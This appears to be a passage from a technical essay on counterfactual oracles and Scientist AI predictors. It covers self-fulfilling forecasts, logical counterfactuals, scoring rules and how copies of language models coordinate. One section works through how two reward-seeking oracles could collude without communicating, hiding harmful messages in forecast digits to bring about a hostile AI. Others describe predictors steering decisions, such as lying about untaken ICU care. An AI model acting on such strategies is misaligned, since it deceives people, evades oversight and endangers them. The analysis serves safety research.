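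The two-forecaster bank run shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose the newspaper and the station use different programs, and depositors run if either forecasts a run. The newspaper's oracle computes its answer for a world where it outputs null. In that world, the station's oracle computes its own answer for a further world where both oracles output null. Nobody runs in that further world because there are no forecasts, so the station's oracle answers 0. Nobody then runs in the first world either, so the newspaper's oracle also answers 0. This removes the self-fulfilling pair of forecasts even though the programs differ.

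The induction gets rid of the circle, but it doesn't get rid of the other oracles' influence. In the linear model with ten oracles that all use different programs, let qₖ be the answer in a world where k of them are active. A lone oracle answers q₁ = 0.1. After that,

qₖ = 0.1 + 0.08(k − 1)qₖ₋₁,

because each of the k − 1 others publishes the answer suited to a world with one fewer oracle. The tenth answer is 26.3 percent. This is below the 35.7 percent that ten forecasters give under ordinary single-instance removal, but most of it still comes from the others' forecasts. With thirteen oracles that each have their own audience, the formula gives 45.8 percent, whereas under ordinary removal the only consistent answer was that a run is certain. If all thirteen published 45.8 percent, the actual chance of a run would be 57.7 percent. The induction therefore gives a definite answer, which is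 valuable, but not an answer about a world without forecasts.

It also depends on what information the other oracle has. Another participant objected that one oracle's null output doesn't inform the other oracle, and that whoever writes the query could mention the null output only by modeling the other oracle. If the station's oracle still predicts that the newspaper will print its usual figure, it will give its own usual answer. The self-fulfilling pair then returns in the bank run, and the ten-oracle answer rises back to 35.7 percent.

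The proposer replied that each oracle could search its simulated world for every computation with the same logical structure as its own, including any model of it inside another oracle, and delete the outputs. The station's oracle would then need no message, because its model of the newspaper's oracle would return null. But the station's oracle may have no such model. It may have learned from old front pages that the newspaper usually prints about twice the bond market's estimate. Nothing in that rule resembles the newspaper's program, so the search would miss it, and the station's oracle would still predict a figure.

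To show that such edits make sense, the proposer described a simulation of the world in which someone watches for any attempt to compute the millionth digit of pi and changes the result to 7. Mathematics books in the simulation would give that digit as 7, and their counts of the 7s in the first n digits would be off by one for every n beyond a million.

The picture becomes harder to follow when somebody in the simulation checks the digit another way. A mathematician might compute 3π directly and divide by three. The editor then has to decide whether this counts as computing pi and, if so, whether to change the quotient or the digits of 3π. The same question arises if a depositor takes the Predictor's probability that there will be no run and subtracts it from 100 percent. The editor could treat the subtraction as another computation of the missing 5 percent, but any rule broad enough to cover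 it may also cover the work of a bank analyst who reaches 5 percent independently.

Finally, an induction needs a last oracle to start from. If people want a forecast and find that the system never gives one, they may build another system. If the replacement also assumes its own absence, it would predict a further replacement, and the chain might never reach a world without forecasters.

### Which machines run the same algorithm?

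Building a functional graph requires separating algorithms from the machines that run them. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a reasoner could recognize that its opponent runs the same algorithm if the opponent's code is written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. They think a functional graph is much harder to build than a causal one.

The philosopher William MacAskill objects that, apart from interpretation, there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in both countries, the two run different algorithms, but if it means "positive" abroad, they run the same algorithm in different notation. The foreign calculator is physically the same in either case, so in MacAskill's view only an interpretation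 of its inputs and outputs can settle what it computes.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they talk of a shared logical object only to simplify the exposition, and they take no position on what computations ultimately are. This doesn't answer MacAskill's point, because they still need a rule for drawing the arrows in their graph. There is a better reply for a Scientist AI, because its developers know which files they shipped and depositors already interpret the figures. If "8%" means the same thing to newspaper readers and radio listeners, that shared reading fixes the notation. The reply is weaker for a rival's system, whose code the developers can't inspect.

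Even within one Scientist AI, it is unclear which computations count as the same algorithm. According to Bengio and colleagues, a Predictor can answer directly or, more slowly, average over explanations from the Explainer, and both methods approximate the same posterior. Suppose the newspaper averages over explanations and gets 8.0 percent, while the station uses the direct method and gets 7.6 percent. If the node in the graph stands for the exact procedure, silencing the newspaper's forecast does not silence the station's. If the node stands for the posterior, the supposition silences both forecasts, along with those of any competent rival that approximates the same posterior.

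Near-copies cause a similar difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who does what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. They would like a graph in which the opponent's act depends partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance, but they have no general method for producing one. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) takes the 80 percent as given, and sets the agent's own act to "cooperate" with certainty and the opponent's with probability 0.8. With the twins' payoffs, cooperating would then be worth $800,000 and defecting $201,000, so an agent doesn't need a perfect twin to have a reason to cooperate.

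That calculation treats correlation as dependence. Last year's Predictor may agree with this year's because both learned from the same balance sheets, but that doesn't mean one would give no answer if the other gave none. Suppose that six of the ten forecasters in the linear model are exact copies and the other four share a different program. If we compute each group's forecast by assuming that only its own program gives no answer and the other answers as usual, the six return 15.6 percent and the four return 17.5. If we instead assume that each forecaster in the other group also has an 80 percent chance of giving no answer, the six return 10.7 percent. We can't determine which figure to use from how often the two programs agree.

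Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to define which computations are running without relying on a human interpreter. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the outputs of programs together. Very roughly, a program is running if its output couldn't have been different without some difference in the physical world. A Predictor that determines a headline would pass this test. A stone wouldn't count as running the Predictor merely because somebody could invent a code that maps the stone's vibrations to the right numbers. The theory addresses MacAskill's objection directly, but it is very abstract. It also starts from hypotheses about how program outputs and physical events are linked, and those links are hard to establish for a trained neural network.

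### Supposing something impossible

Even with a complete list of copies, we wouldn't know what would follow if the algorithm's output were different. A program that returns 8 percent for a given input does so in every possible world, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336 in all of them. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* illustrates the difficulty with a robot that learns that its source code is A. The robot believes it can take action X or Y, and takes X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. To work out what would have happened if it had taken Y, it must suppose either that A outputs Y, which it doesn't, or that its code was never A.

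Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard philosophical account of counterfactuals, on which "if P had been true, Q would have been" holds, roughly, when Q is true in the closest possible worlds where P is true. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the statement counts as true whatever Q is, like the claims about heatstroke in the Celsius and Fahrenheit example. Philosophers call counterfactuals with impossible premises counterpossibles, and they disagree about whether all of them are trivially true. Some who deny this add impossible worlds to the account, so that some impossible suppositions can be closer to reality than others.

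Computability theory provides one of the better arguments against triviality. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence of first-order logic is valid. If there were one, there would also be an algorithm for deciding whether a computer program will eventually halt, since the halting problem reduces to the validity problem. But it seems false that there would also be an algorithm for deciding every truth of arithmetic, which is a harder problem. Experts easily tell the good inference from the bad one, even though both start from an impossible premise.

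The example may not help much with a Predictor, because it is mathematically impossible for a particular program to return something other than its actual output. The example's premise isn't mathematically impossible, since its statements use the everyday notion of an algorithm. *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* stresses that these statements don't suppose that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can decide first-order logic. The subject is still developing, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a recent attempt at a formal logic for impossible premises.

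Decision theorists have also tried using mathematical proof to determine what follows from a policy. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that considers possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that some policy would lead to it. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. The agent doesn't need a list of its copies, because any valid proof has to account for them. The method is a definition rather than a usable program, since it requires knowing whether a proof exists at all.

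Judging an action by what the agent can prove would follow from it fails because a contradiction implies everything. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10, and finds a proof that it will take the $5. It can then also prove that if it took the $10 it would get nothing, because it has already proved that it won't take the $10. If the agent relies on this second proof, it takes the $5, which makes the conclusion of the first proof true. Soares and Fallenstein's agent can make the opposite mistake. Once it proves that it won't adopt some policy, it can prove that the policy leads to the best possible outcome.

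Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate real consequences from spurious ones. Proving a spurious consequence requires first refuting the premise, so the proof should be about as long as the refutation. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample in which action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while another action yields 5. Mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 looks better.

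Now suppose the agent takes action 1 only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that doing so pays 10. The trouble comes in four steps:

1. If the agent took action 1, Peano arithmetic would prove that action 1 pays 10.
2. It would also prove that the agent took action 1, since anyone can verify this by following the program.
3. Together these would prove that the payoff is 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
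4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if the agent took action 1, it would get 0.

The agent therefore settles for a payoff of 5. The proof that action 1 yields 0 is short, but Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove that the agent avoids action 1, because such a proof would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Under the proof-length test, the payoff of 0 is therefore a real consequence of taking action 1, even though choosing an action can't make arithmetic inconsistent.

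Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem is much the same. A troll will blow up a bridge if an inconsistency in an agent's reasoning leads it to cross. The agent proves that crossing would mean its reasoning was inconsistent, so it stays off a bridge that was safe. A Predictor that reasoned this way about its own null output might forecast disaster at the bank without considering the depositors.

Other proposals don't use proof as the standard. *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs* treats statements as more or less similar instead of true or false, so that proving a theorem amounts to finding a path through an infinite maze. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of learning among multiple agents, builds the functional relations between agents' policies into the model from the start. Under its definitions, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a one-shot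 prisoner's dilemma. The approach works when everyone agrees on these relations, but it doesn't show how to discover them.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider that discovery perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Pearl's methods can uncover causal structure from observations and experiments, but nobody can run an experiment in which a fixed program gives a different output for the same input, since changing the code would make it a different program. Yudkowsky and Soares take some comfort from mathematicians, who regularly work out what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even when that assumption turns out to be contradictory.

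### Using the supposition for a forecast

According to *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals*, suppositions like the one in the mathematicians' example are valid only as long as the reasoner doesn't know that they are false. An agent deliberating about a choice usually meets this condition, because she doesn't yet know what she will choose, but a Predictor asked about its own null output may not. A capable Predictor could compute the answer to the plain bank question, find 8 percent, and learn that the output isn't null.

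Agents can also tolerate some oddity in their suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these suppositions to notes on scratch paper, which are tools for choosing and not beliefs about the world. They defend functional decision theory mainly by its results, such as that agents who follow it each leave the twin prisoner's dilemma with a million dollars. A forecast can't be defended in a similar way, because the bank supervisor wants the number itself, and no later event will show whether 10 percent was the right figure for a world in which the program output null.

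In other ways, a forecaster has an easier task. The five-and-ten problem arises because the agent rejects an option based on a false belief about it, and so never discovers that the belief is false. A Predictor doesn't choose among actions, and the question about its null output is a different query from the plain one. A mistaken answer can still cause harm if people act on it, but the Predictor makes no decision that would keep the mistake from being discovered.

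A forecaster can also replace the impossible premise with a possible one, such as someone installing a different program that returns a blank to everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the corresponding question for agents: "What if I made my decisions using a different decision function?" They reject it because anyone predicting the original function would have to respond as if that function had changed, which brings back the impossible supposition. This objection is much weaker for the bank, because depositors react mainly to the figures they can see and few of them privately simulate the Predictor. If every machine running the program returned a blank, the two-copy model would again give 10 percent, and no mathematical fact would have to be different.

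A counterfactual that silences particular machines requires someone to know where those machines are. A logical counterfactual, if it worked, would also silence an unlisted copy on a trader's private server. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes the general point that the counterfactuals people know how to implement for oracles are less safe than some they don't know how to implement.

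## Whether copies could act together without communicating

In the examples so far, copies distort one another's forecasts unintentionally. Copies that sought a reward might do so deliberately. According to one argument in the online discussion of counterfactual oracles, two such copies could help each other get a higher reward, at people's expense, without exchanging a message.

### A deal between two oracles

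A counterfactual oracle earns reward only when an erasure hides its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating its own readers. But when its answer is hidden, people will usually still be able to read the answer of a second oracle whose erasures happen separately. Suppose each oracle could give an answer that leads its readers to build a hostile AI, which then makes the other oracle's forecast come true. Each oracle would benefit from the other's harmful answer, though not from its own.

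To illustrate the incentives, suppose each oracle has a separate 1 percent chance of erasure and rewards run from 0 to 1. An honest forecast earns 0.70 on average. Hiding a harmful message in the last digits makes the forecast slightly less accurate and lowers its average reward to 0.69. If the second oracle's harmful message gets out, the hostile AI gives the first oracle a reward of 1 if it also sent one, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the first oracle's expected reward when an erasure hides its answer.

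| | Second oracle is honest | Second oracle sends the harmful message |
|---|---|---|
| First oracle is honest | 0.700 | 0.007 |
| First oracle sends the harmful message | 0.690 | 0.997 |

Each oracle does best by matching the other, whether the other answers honestly or sends the harmful message, but both do better if both send it. Two oracles that follow functional decision theory, and know that they reason alike, would therefore send it. An oracle that follows causal decision theory has no reason to send it first, but has a reason to send it if it can predict that the other has already committed to doing so. Making one's own oracle a causal reasoner is therefore not enough if somebody else built the other one. The oracles also don't have to trust each other, because the hostile AI can check afterwards what each of them said.

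The opportunity disappears if the oracles share a single random draw, since an erasure that hides one answer hides the other too, or if people build only one oracle. But these precautions work only if the oracle is sure they have been taken. An oracle that only suspects that others exist could send a message leading to an AI that looks for other oracles and rewards those that did the same. With the numbers above, sending the message is worthwhile if the oracle puts the chance of a willing partner above about 1 percent. Oracles that know little about the world would find it hardest to rule out a partner, so the problem could appear early in their development.

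Two practical obstacles are that the hostile AI has to exist before the scorer checks the other oracle's forecast, and that the message has to fit into the answer. A probability rounded to a whole percentage carries less than 7 bits of information. Oracles limited to short answers could each supply a fragment, but a message of a million bits would take about 150,000 of these percentages.

### An oracle that rejects every deal

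The remedy proposed in the same discussion is to build oracles that refuse all such deals, good or bad. The oracle chooses its answer in two steps:

1. It supposes that its own algorithm gives a harmless default answer, such as a blank, wherever anyone runs it, and works out how other oracles would respond.
2. It holds those responses fixed and picks whichever answer earns it the most.

In the example, if the first oracle gives a blank answer, the second has no partner and does best by being honest. The first oracle's best reply to an honest partner is also honesty, so neither oracle keeps to the deal. The supposition in the first step is the same as in the silent-algorithm proposal of the last section, so here too it is hard to decide which computations count as the oracle's own.

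The method fails against a partner that sends the harmful message no matter what, because joining in is then the best reply. Other oracles therefore have an incentive to appear committed to sending it even when they aren't, and the first oracle has to recognize when they are bluffing. It also has to consider whether an earlier system made its partner inflexible so that the first oracle would join in.

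Refusing every deal also has disadvantages. The oracle predicts how others would respond to its default, but they will respond to its actual answer. In games where both players gain by matching, it plays its default against a copy of itself, so the developers have to choose a safe default. It defects against its copy in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent with this rule would do better without it and would try to design successors that lack it, so the developers would also have to make sure training didn't remove the rule.

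The oracle must also be able to identify which oracle it is. Otherwise, even a causal reasoner may choose the policy that would be best for all the oracles it might be, which makes the deal possible again. The suggested fix is to instruct it to act as the oracle in this box, at this time, answering this question, even if it is somewhere else. One critic replied that nothing makes "this box" special to a trained model, since a distant simulator could feed it the same input with the same instruction. The newspaper's and the radio station's instances have a milder form of this problem because they can't identify which outlet they are serving.

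### Predictors with nothing to trade for

A Scientist AI is meant to avoid these deals by having no reward to bargain over. Nothing in its training rewards the effects of its answers, so there are no payoffs to put in the table. The Predictor might use another system's willingness to make a deal in a forecast, but only as it would use any other fact about the world.

Bengio and colleagues also give this indifference a mathematical form. If futures that the prior treats as equally likely are swapped, a predictor that is indifferent to the outcome should give the same probabilities as before, and the Bayesian posterior does. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line, partly in response to the predictor's forecasts. A predictor that passes this test can't steer the marker from both sides toward a point five steps to the right of the start, because in the mirror image it would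 have to steer toward the point five steps to the left. It could still steer the marker back to the start, which is its own mirror image, so the test rules out many goals but not all.

### Harmful answers without a motive

Even without a reward, predictors can cause harm together in another way. The stock and crop oracles of the last section had no motive, so making them causal reasoners or keeping them from planning ahead would not have helped. Whether predictors arrive at answers that jointly cause harm depends on how they compute their forecasts.

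A small model shows how learning alone can lead there. A predictor announces either A or B. If it announces A, then A happens 99 percent of the time, and if it announces B, then B always happens. The predictor doesn't know that its announcements affect the outcome. It assumes that A has a fixed probability, and it announces A at random as often as it has seen A happen. If it announces A half the time, A happens 49.5 percent of the time, so it will then announce A slightly less often. If each new version learns only from the latest batch of outcomes, the share of A falls by 1 percent per version and halves after 69 versions. Eventually the predictor announces only B. If A means that a bank survives and B means that it fails, the predictor ends up causing the failure because its predictions of failure came true slightly more reliably than its predictions of survival.

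A Scientist AI should escape this particular loop because it treats its deployed answers as interventions and so can learn their effects. This depends on learning those effects correctly, which is hard to do from old records.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a predictor that can't recognize itself in the world it describes can still make self-fulfilling predictions if its model of the world includes accurate predictors. Suppose the radio station's system has learned that the newspaper's forecasts are always well calibrated. It makes its own forecasts by drafting a story about the coming month and revising whatever seems implausible. Its first draft has the newspaper printing a 70 percent chance of a bank run. The formula for the newspaper's bank then gives a 71.8 percent chance of a run. Because the system treats the newspaper's forecasts as accurate,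 it changes the printed figure to match, which raises the chance again. The figures drift up to 90 percent, just as they would if the newspaper kept revising its own forecast. The system doesn't need a concept of itself to do this, and it doesn't need to share any code with the newspaper's system.

When a reader asked for more detail, the post's author conceded that the process isn't certain to happen. Changing the forecast to fit the events, or the events to fit the forecast, could make another part of the story less plausible. But a story in which the forecast comes true is still among the most plausible, so a good search will tend to find it. A system that keeps a million drafts and discards the incoherent ones could be left with only self-fulfilling prophecies. The suggested remedy, like the safeguard that Hubinger and colleagues wanted, is to suppose that people ignore every highly accurate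 predictor, present or future.

The harm such an answer could do probably depends on its length. A single probability can do little except alarm or reassure its readers, but a long text could have many self-consistent versions, some of which might be harmful in ways nobody thinks to check. A Predictor reduces this risk by returning one probability at a time, although a Scaffold could assemble thousands of them into a longer answer.

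### Ten thousand errors at once

Real Predictors would only approximate the posterior, and their errors might happen to serve a harmful end. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely for harms that require many errors in the same direction. Their example is a Predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of them. Suppose that, among Predictors with the same training loss, 1 percent would make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be

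0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

But one Predictor screens all the conversations, and it returns the same number whenever it gets the same query. If the 100 users had identical conversations, there would be only 100 different queries, and the same calculation would give 0.01^100, or 10^−200. That is still negligible, but the exponent has shrunk by 99 percent. Real conversations would differ, but the same weights would process all of them, so a mistake about one lonely user is likely to recur with the next.

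A single shared blind spot matters much more than repeated queries. Suppose one Predictor in a thousand has never learned that gradual influence can be harmful, and so has a 99.9 percent chance of missing each dangerous reply. About one Predictor in 22 million would then miss all 10,000 dangerous replies, even though the average error rate could still be 1 percent. That risk may be acceptable, but it is no longer astronomically small.

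Bengio and colleagues call the 1 percent illustrative and say that their theorem does not assume independence. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by the product of the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training and the largest factor by which training could multiply such a fraction. Shared weights don't invalidate the theorem, but they make it harder to show that the initial fraction is small.

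The appendix has a more careful argument, which also depends on how freely errors can vary. In its simplest case, a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, and the Predictor is dangerous only if a large share of its squared error falls within m particular dimensions. If m is 100 and the required share is one half, the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous is at most about 10^−3,506 when d is 10,000 and 10^−111 when d is 1,000. When d is 200, the argument gives no useful bound, because an average Predictor already has half its squared error in those m dimensions. The effective d could be far smaller than the enormous number of possible queries, because a network's answers to them don't vary independently. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalizes.

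All copies of one version count as a single Predictor here, so the theorem covers them together. It doesn't cover last year's version running alongside this year's, or alongside a rival's model, because the framework doesn't yet address interacting Predictors. The shared errors measured in today's language models suggest that different versions and rival models wouldn't fail independently either.

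### Setting predictors against each other

Another approach accepts that predictors may act to raise their scores, and changes the scoring so that steering events doesn't help them do so. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. A predictor that maximizes its expected accuracy will forecast exactly 70 percent, because the patient then gets no extra care and will probably die, as forecast.

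The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one assuming extra care and one assuming none, and then choose. But it can only check the forecast for the option it takes, so the predictor can give a false forecast for the other without penalty. Under a logarithmic score, where higher is better, accurate forecasts lead the hospital to give the extra care, and the predictor's expected score is −0.50. If the predictor instead forecasts that 95 percent of such patients die even with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The predictor's correct forecast that 90 percent die without extra care then has an expected score of −0.33.

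Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose two predictors both tell the lie about extra care. The hospital withholds it, and each gets zero. If one of them switches to the honest 20 percent, the hospital follows the more hopeful forecast and treats the patient. The honest predictor's raw score then averages −0.50 and the liar's −2.41, so the honest predictor's final score averages 1.91. Steering the hospital toward an easy case no longer improves a predictor's final score, because it helps both predictors equally and the subtraction cancels the gain. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can make honesty optimal while letting the hospital always choose the best option.

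The proof assumes that the predictors have the same information. If one of them knows nothing, its score hardly varies, and the other can again gain by steering. Copies of one model know the same things, but if they always give the same answer, they always tie, and both score zero whether they lie or tell the truth. A copy that takes this into account has no reason to steer or to be accurate.

*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, an informal account of the same research, proposes a solution in which each copy reasons causally and treats the other's answer as beyond its control, even though the two answers will match. Ensuring that a model reasons this way, and continues to, remains an open problem.

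Ordinary training can have the same effect without any reasoning by the model. In Hudson's experiments, small networks predicted the results of eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes, for a simulated decision-maker. In one setup, the network competed against its own current prediction, which the training step treated as a fixed number. In another, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different predictions, which competed with each other. In both setups, the predictions became more accurate and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Networks trained without competition learned to steer, predicting the chosen action best while their overall accuracy fell sharply after an initial rise. Competition between slightly different predictions also removed steering that a network had already learned, and it worked faster than competition between identical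 predictions. These networks had no model of their opponents, so the experiments don't show what a more capable copy would do.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt that capable copies would reason causally by default. Its agents seek reward and use Bayesian prediction, but they are uncertain about themselves as well as the rest of the world, so they predict their own actions along with their observations. An agent that expects to cooperate therefore has evidence that others running similar algorithms will cooperate too. Agents that treat themselves as separate from the world lack this evidence. The theory's idealized agents can also form consistent predictions of one another, including predictions about each other's predictions, to any depth. A Predictor that forecasts a world containing its own copies has to do something similar, though it has no reward to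 pursue.

Zero-sum scoring doesn't prevent harmful answers that arise without a motive. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* also considers plain forecasts, where one predictor publishes first and the others' forecasts stay hidden until the outcome is known. If self-consistent forecasts exist, all the predictors will agree on one, but the scoring gives them no reason to prefer any particular one. For the newspaper's bank, they would have no reason to prefer 10 percent to 90. A Scientist AI could not adopt the scheme directly, because its training rules forbid the kind of feedback that comes from scoring released forecasts against later events.

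### How language models treat their copies

Experiments with current language models show that copies can coordinate well when they all gain from it. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, had agents running identical models choose goals on a shared 20-by-20 map. After exchanging rankings of the goals, agents that wanted the same one each named a winner, without discussion. They tested seven models on 100 maps, with five trials per map. Agents running five of the models agreed on the first attempt in more than 90 percent of conflicts, and those running the best two agreed in 96.6 and 99.0 percent. Two agents that each tossed a coin to pick the winner would agree half the time.

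Having the same weights helps copies coordinate only in some games. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests independent copies of one model in single-round games without communication, and distinguishes games where players must choose the same action from games where they must take different roles. In one example, both copies choose action A and receive 3 and 2, whereas the equilibrium in which players randomize gives each only 1.2. Deterministic copies with identical inputs always choose the same action, so they can't divide up roles. The deal between two oracles requires only that they choose the same action, but a plan in which each oracle supplies a different fragment of a message would need something to tell the copies apart, such as different queries.

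Systems from different developers might also be able to match their choices without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies this using focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for options that stand out enough for people to converge on them. Two strangers trying to name the same number between 1 and 100 would succeed 1 percent of the time if they picked at random, but they can do much better if one number seems the obvious choice to both.

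Models might also cooperate because they believe they are alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes an experiment that told agents how similar they were, and cooperation emerged as the stated similarity rose. One measure of similarity was how often two agents gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions about decision theory, including one about exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma. Agents answering at random would match 34.1 percent of the time, so a score of 40 percent would be weak evidence of similarity. The agents may have reasoned that a similar player would choose as they did, or they may have picked up a human habit of favoring one's own kind. In either case, the experimenters told the agents how similar they were, while copies outside the experiment would have to work that out for themselves.

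*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) argues for judging such matters by what agents do, because their written reasoning is an imperfect guide to their behavior. Its test case is a simulated agent that completes tasks to pay for its own upkeep.

Models have been much less reliable at recognizing their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models to name the author of a text, and only five ever named themselves for 100-word texts and only four for 500-word texts. When asked only whether they had written a text, GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never answered yes, even for their own work. Some other models often answered yes regardless of who had written the text. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) cites an earlier test in which only 4 of 48 models showed that they understood what they were and how people had developed them.

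*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews other studies in which some models recognized their own text at rates clearly above chance, and one in which models simply picked whichever answer they thought best. It also finds that models judge whether they meant to write some text by comparing it with their own earlier internal activity. This could help a model recognize its own words within one run, but not another instance's words, because it would have no such activity to compare them with.

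Recognition may also depend on chat training. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), earlier researchers found that the chat-trained version of a Llama 3 model could recognize its own writing across several tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly. A Predictor would have no chat training, so it might be worse at this than today's assistants. That is only mildly reassuring, because the agents on the grid could agree on a winner without recognizing one another.

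## Removing all instances together

Copies can do harm together without coordinating or making any mistakes. Fifty accurate forecasts might each make depositors slightly more nervous and together cause a banking panic that no single forecast would have caused alone. Someone who imagined removing just one forecast at a time would conclude each time that it hardly mattered.

### Harm that no single answer causes

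In the 2026 framework, Bengio and colleagues define two measures of harm. Both measure how much the system's answers raise the log-odds (written "logit" below) of a harmful event H that people specify in advance, such as a nationwide banking panic.

The per-answer measure compares releasing one answer, q, with abstaining on that query. The rule for every other query stays the same:

logit Q(H | do(this answer = q)) − logit Q(H | do(this answer = abstention)).

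If the increase reaches a threshold, α, the Scaffold abstains. The whole-deployment measure compares applying this rule to every query with abstaining on every query:

logit P(H | do(all answers follow the rule)) − logit P(H | do(all answers = abstention)).

Q is the Predictor's estimate of the exact posterior, P. A Predictor counts as dangerous if the whole-deployment measure exceeds a separate limit, A_safe. Abstaining on every query removes all instances of one version together.

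The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a panic has a 0.1 percent chance if the system releases no forecasts, and α is 0.1. The system then releases fifty forecasts about fifty banks, each of which adds 0.09 to the log-odds of a panic. Every forecast passes the per-answer check. Together they add 4.5, which raises the chance of a panic to about 8 percent.

Answers with large effects can also get past the check if they reveal the same news. Suppose the fund that repays depositors of failed banks is in trouble. One user asks whether the fund will run out of money this year, and another asks whether it will last the year. Either answer alone would reveal the trouble and raise the chance of a panic from 0.1 to 50 percent, and releasing the other as well would add nothing.

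If the Scaffold is going to release both answers, the per-answer measure is zero for each, because the news would get out through the other one anyway, so both pass. If the Scaffold is going to withhold both, releasing either would add 6.9 to the log-odds, so it should withhold both. The per-answer rule is therefore consistent with both a safe outcome and an even chance of a national panic, and it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

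Bengio and colleagues point out that many acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect. They say the whole-deployment condition "must be checked or assumed" for each harmful event and each way of deploying the system. Better prediction wouldn't remove this need, since every probability in the two examples could be exactly right. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed having a second instance judge whether revealing an answer would cause harm. That check could also miss the combined effect if the instance considers answers one at a time.

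The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed similar cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person made a difference to whether he died. In another, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by too little for anyone to notice, but together the presses leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

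The shooting is an example of overdetermination, in which an event has more than one sufficient cause. A common remedy is to test each cause as if the other were absent. If the second gun had jammed, the outcome would have depended on the first shot. This remedy works for the two answers about the insurance fund, since each adds 6.9 when the other is withheld. It doesn't help with the fifty forecasts, because each adds 0.09 regardless of the others, and the problem appears only when they are counted together.

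Within a single system, a risk budget could account for the combined effect of the answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe among the releases, provided that someone can establish how the per-answer changes combine. One way to make them additive is to order the queries and measure each answer with all earlier decisions in place and all later answers withheld. If the background evidence stays fixed, the intermediate terms cancel and the changes sum exactly to the whole-deployment measure. The Scaffold would then withhold both answers about the insurance fund. With a budget of 1, it could release 11 of the fifty forecasts, leaving the chance of a panic at 0.27 percent.

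The other 39 banks would go without a forecast only because somebody asked about them later. Anyone could also use up the budget on trivial questions. Bengio and colleagues leave the rules for using and resetting the budget to future work.

A budget for one developer's system also doesn't cover other developers' systems. Suppose ten developers each keep their whole deployment within a budget of 0.5. If their effects add up, the chance of a panic rises from 0.1 percent to 13 percent. Each developer compares its own deployment with its own silence while the other nine continue to answer, so its measure removes only one of the ten deployments.

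### How wide "all" should be

Parfit also had to decide who belonged to the group that did the harm. If the two gunmen and a passer-by had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but the passer-by didn't help to kill him. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This test includes both answers about the insurance fund but excludes a weather forecast.

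The test is less helpful when many small effects add up. To keep the chance of a panic below 1 percent, the Scaffold could withhold any 25 of the fifty forecasts, so a vast number of groups tie for smallest. A bank supervisor who wants to know the risk without the forecasts' influence needs only to remove every forecast that matters.

How much influence remains under each choice of scope depends on whose forecasts people listen to. In the linear model of the earlier sections, a run has a 10 percent chance without forecasts, and forecasts have a total influence of 0.8. Suppose the answer to one query contributes 0.2 of that total, the same version's other answers 0.2, earlier versions 0.1, similar models from other developers 0.2 and all other AI systems 0.1. Suppose also that every source that remains keeps publishing a forecast of 50 percent.

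| Scope of the removal | What still leaks in | Chance of a run | How the imagined world differs from ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | Rewordings and related questions put to the same version | 40% | One answer is blank |
| One version | Earlier versions, rival models | 30% | A forecasting service has gone silent |
| All versions | Rival models | 25% | A developer has left the market |
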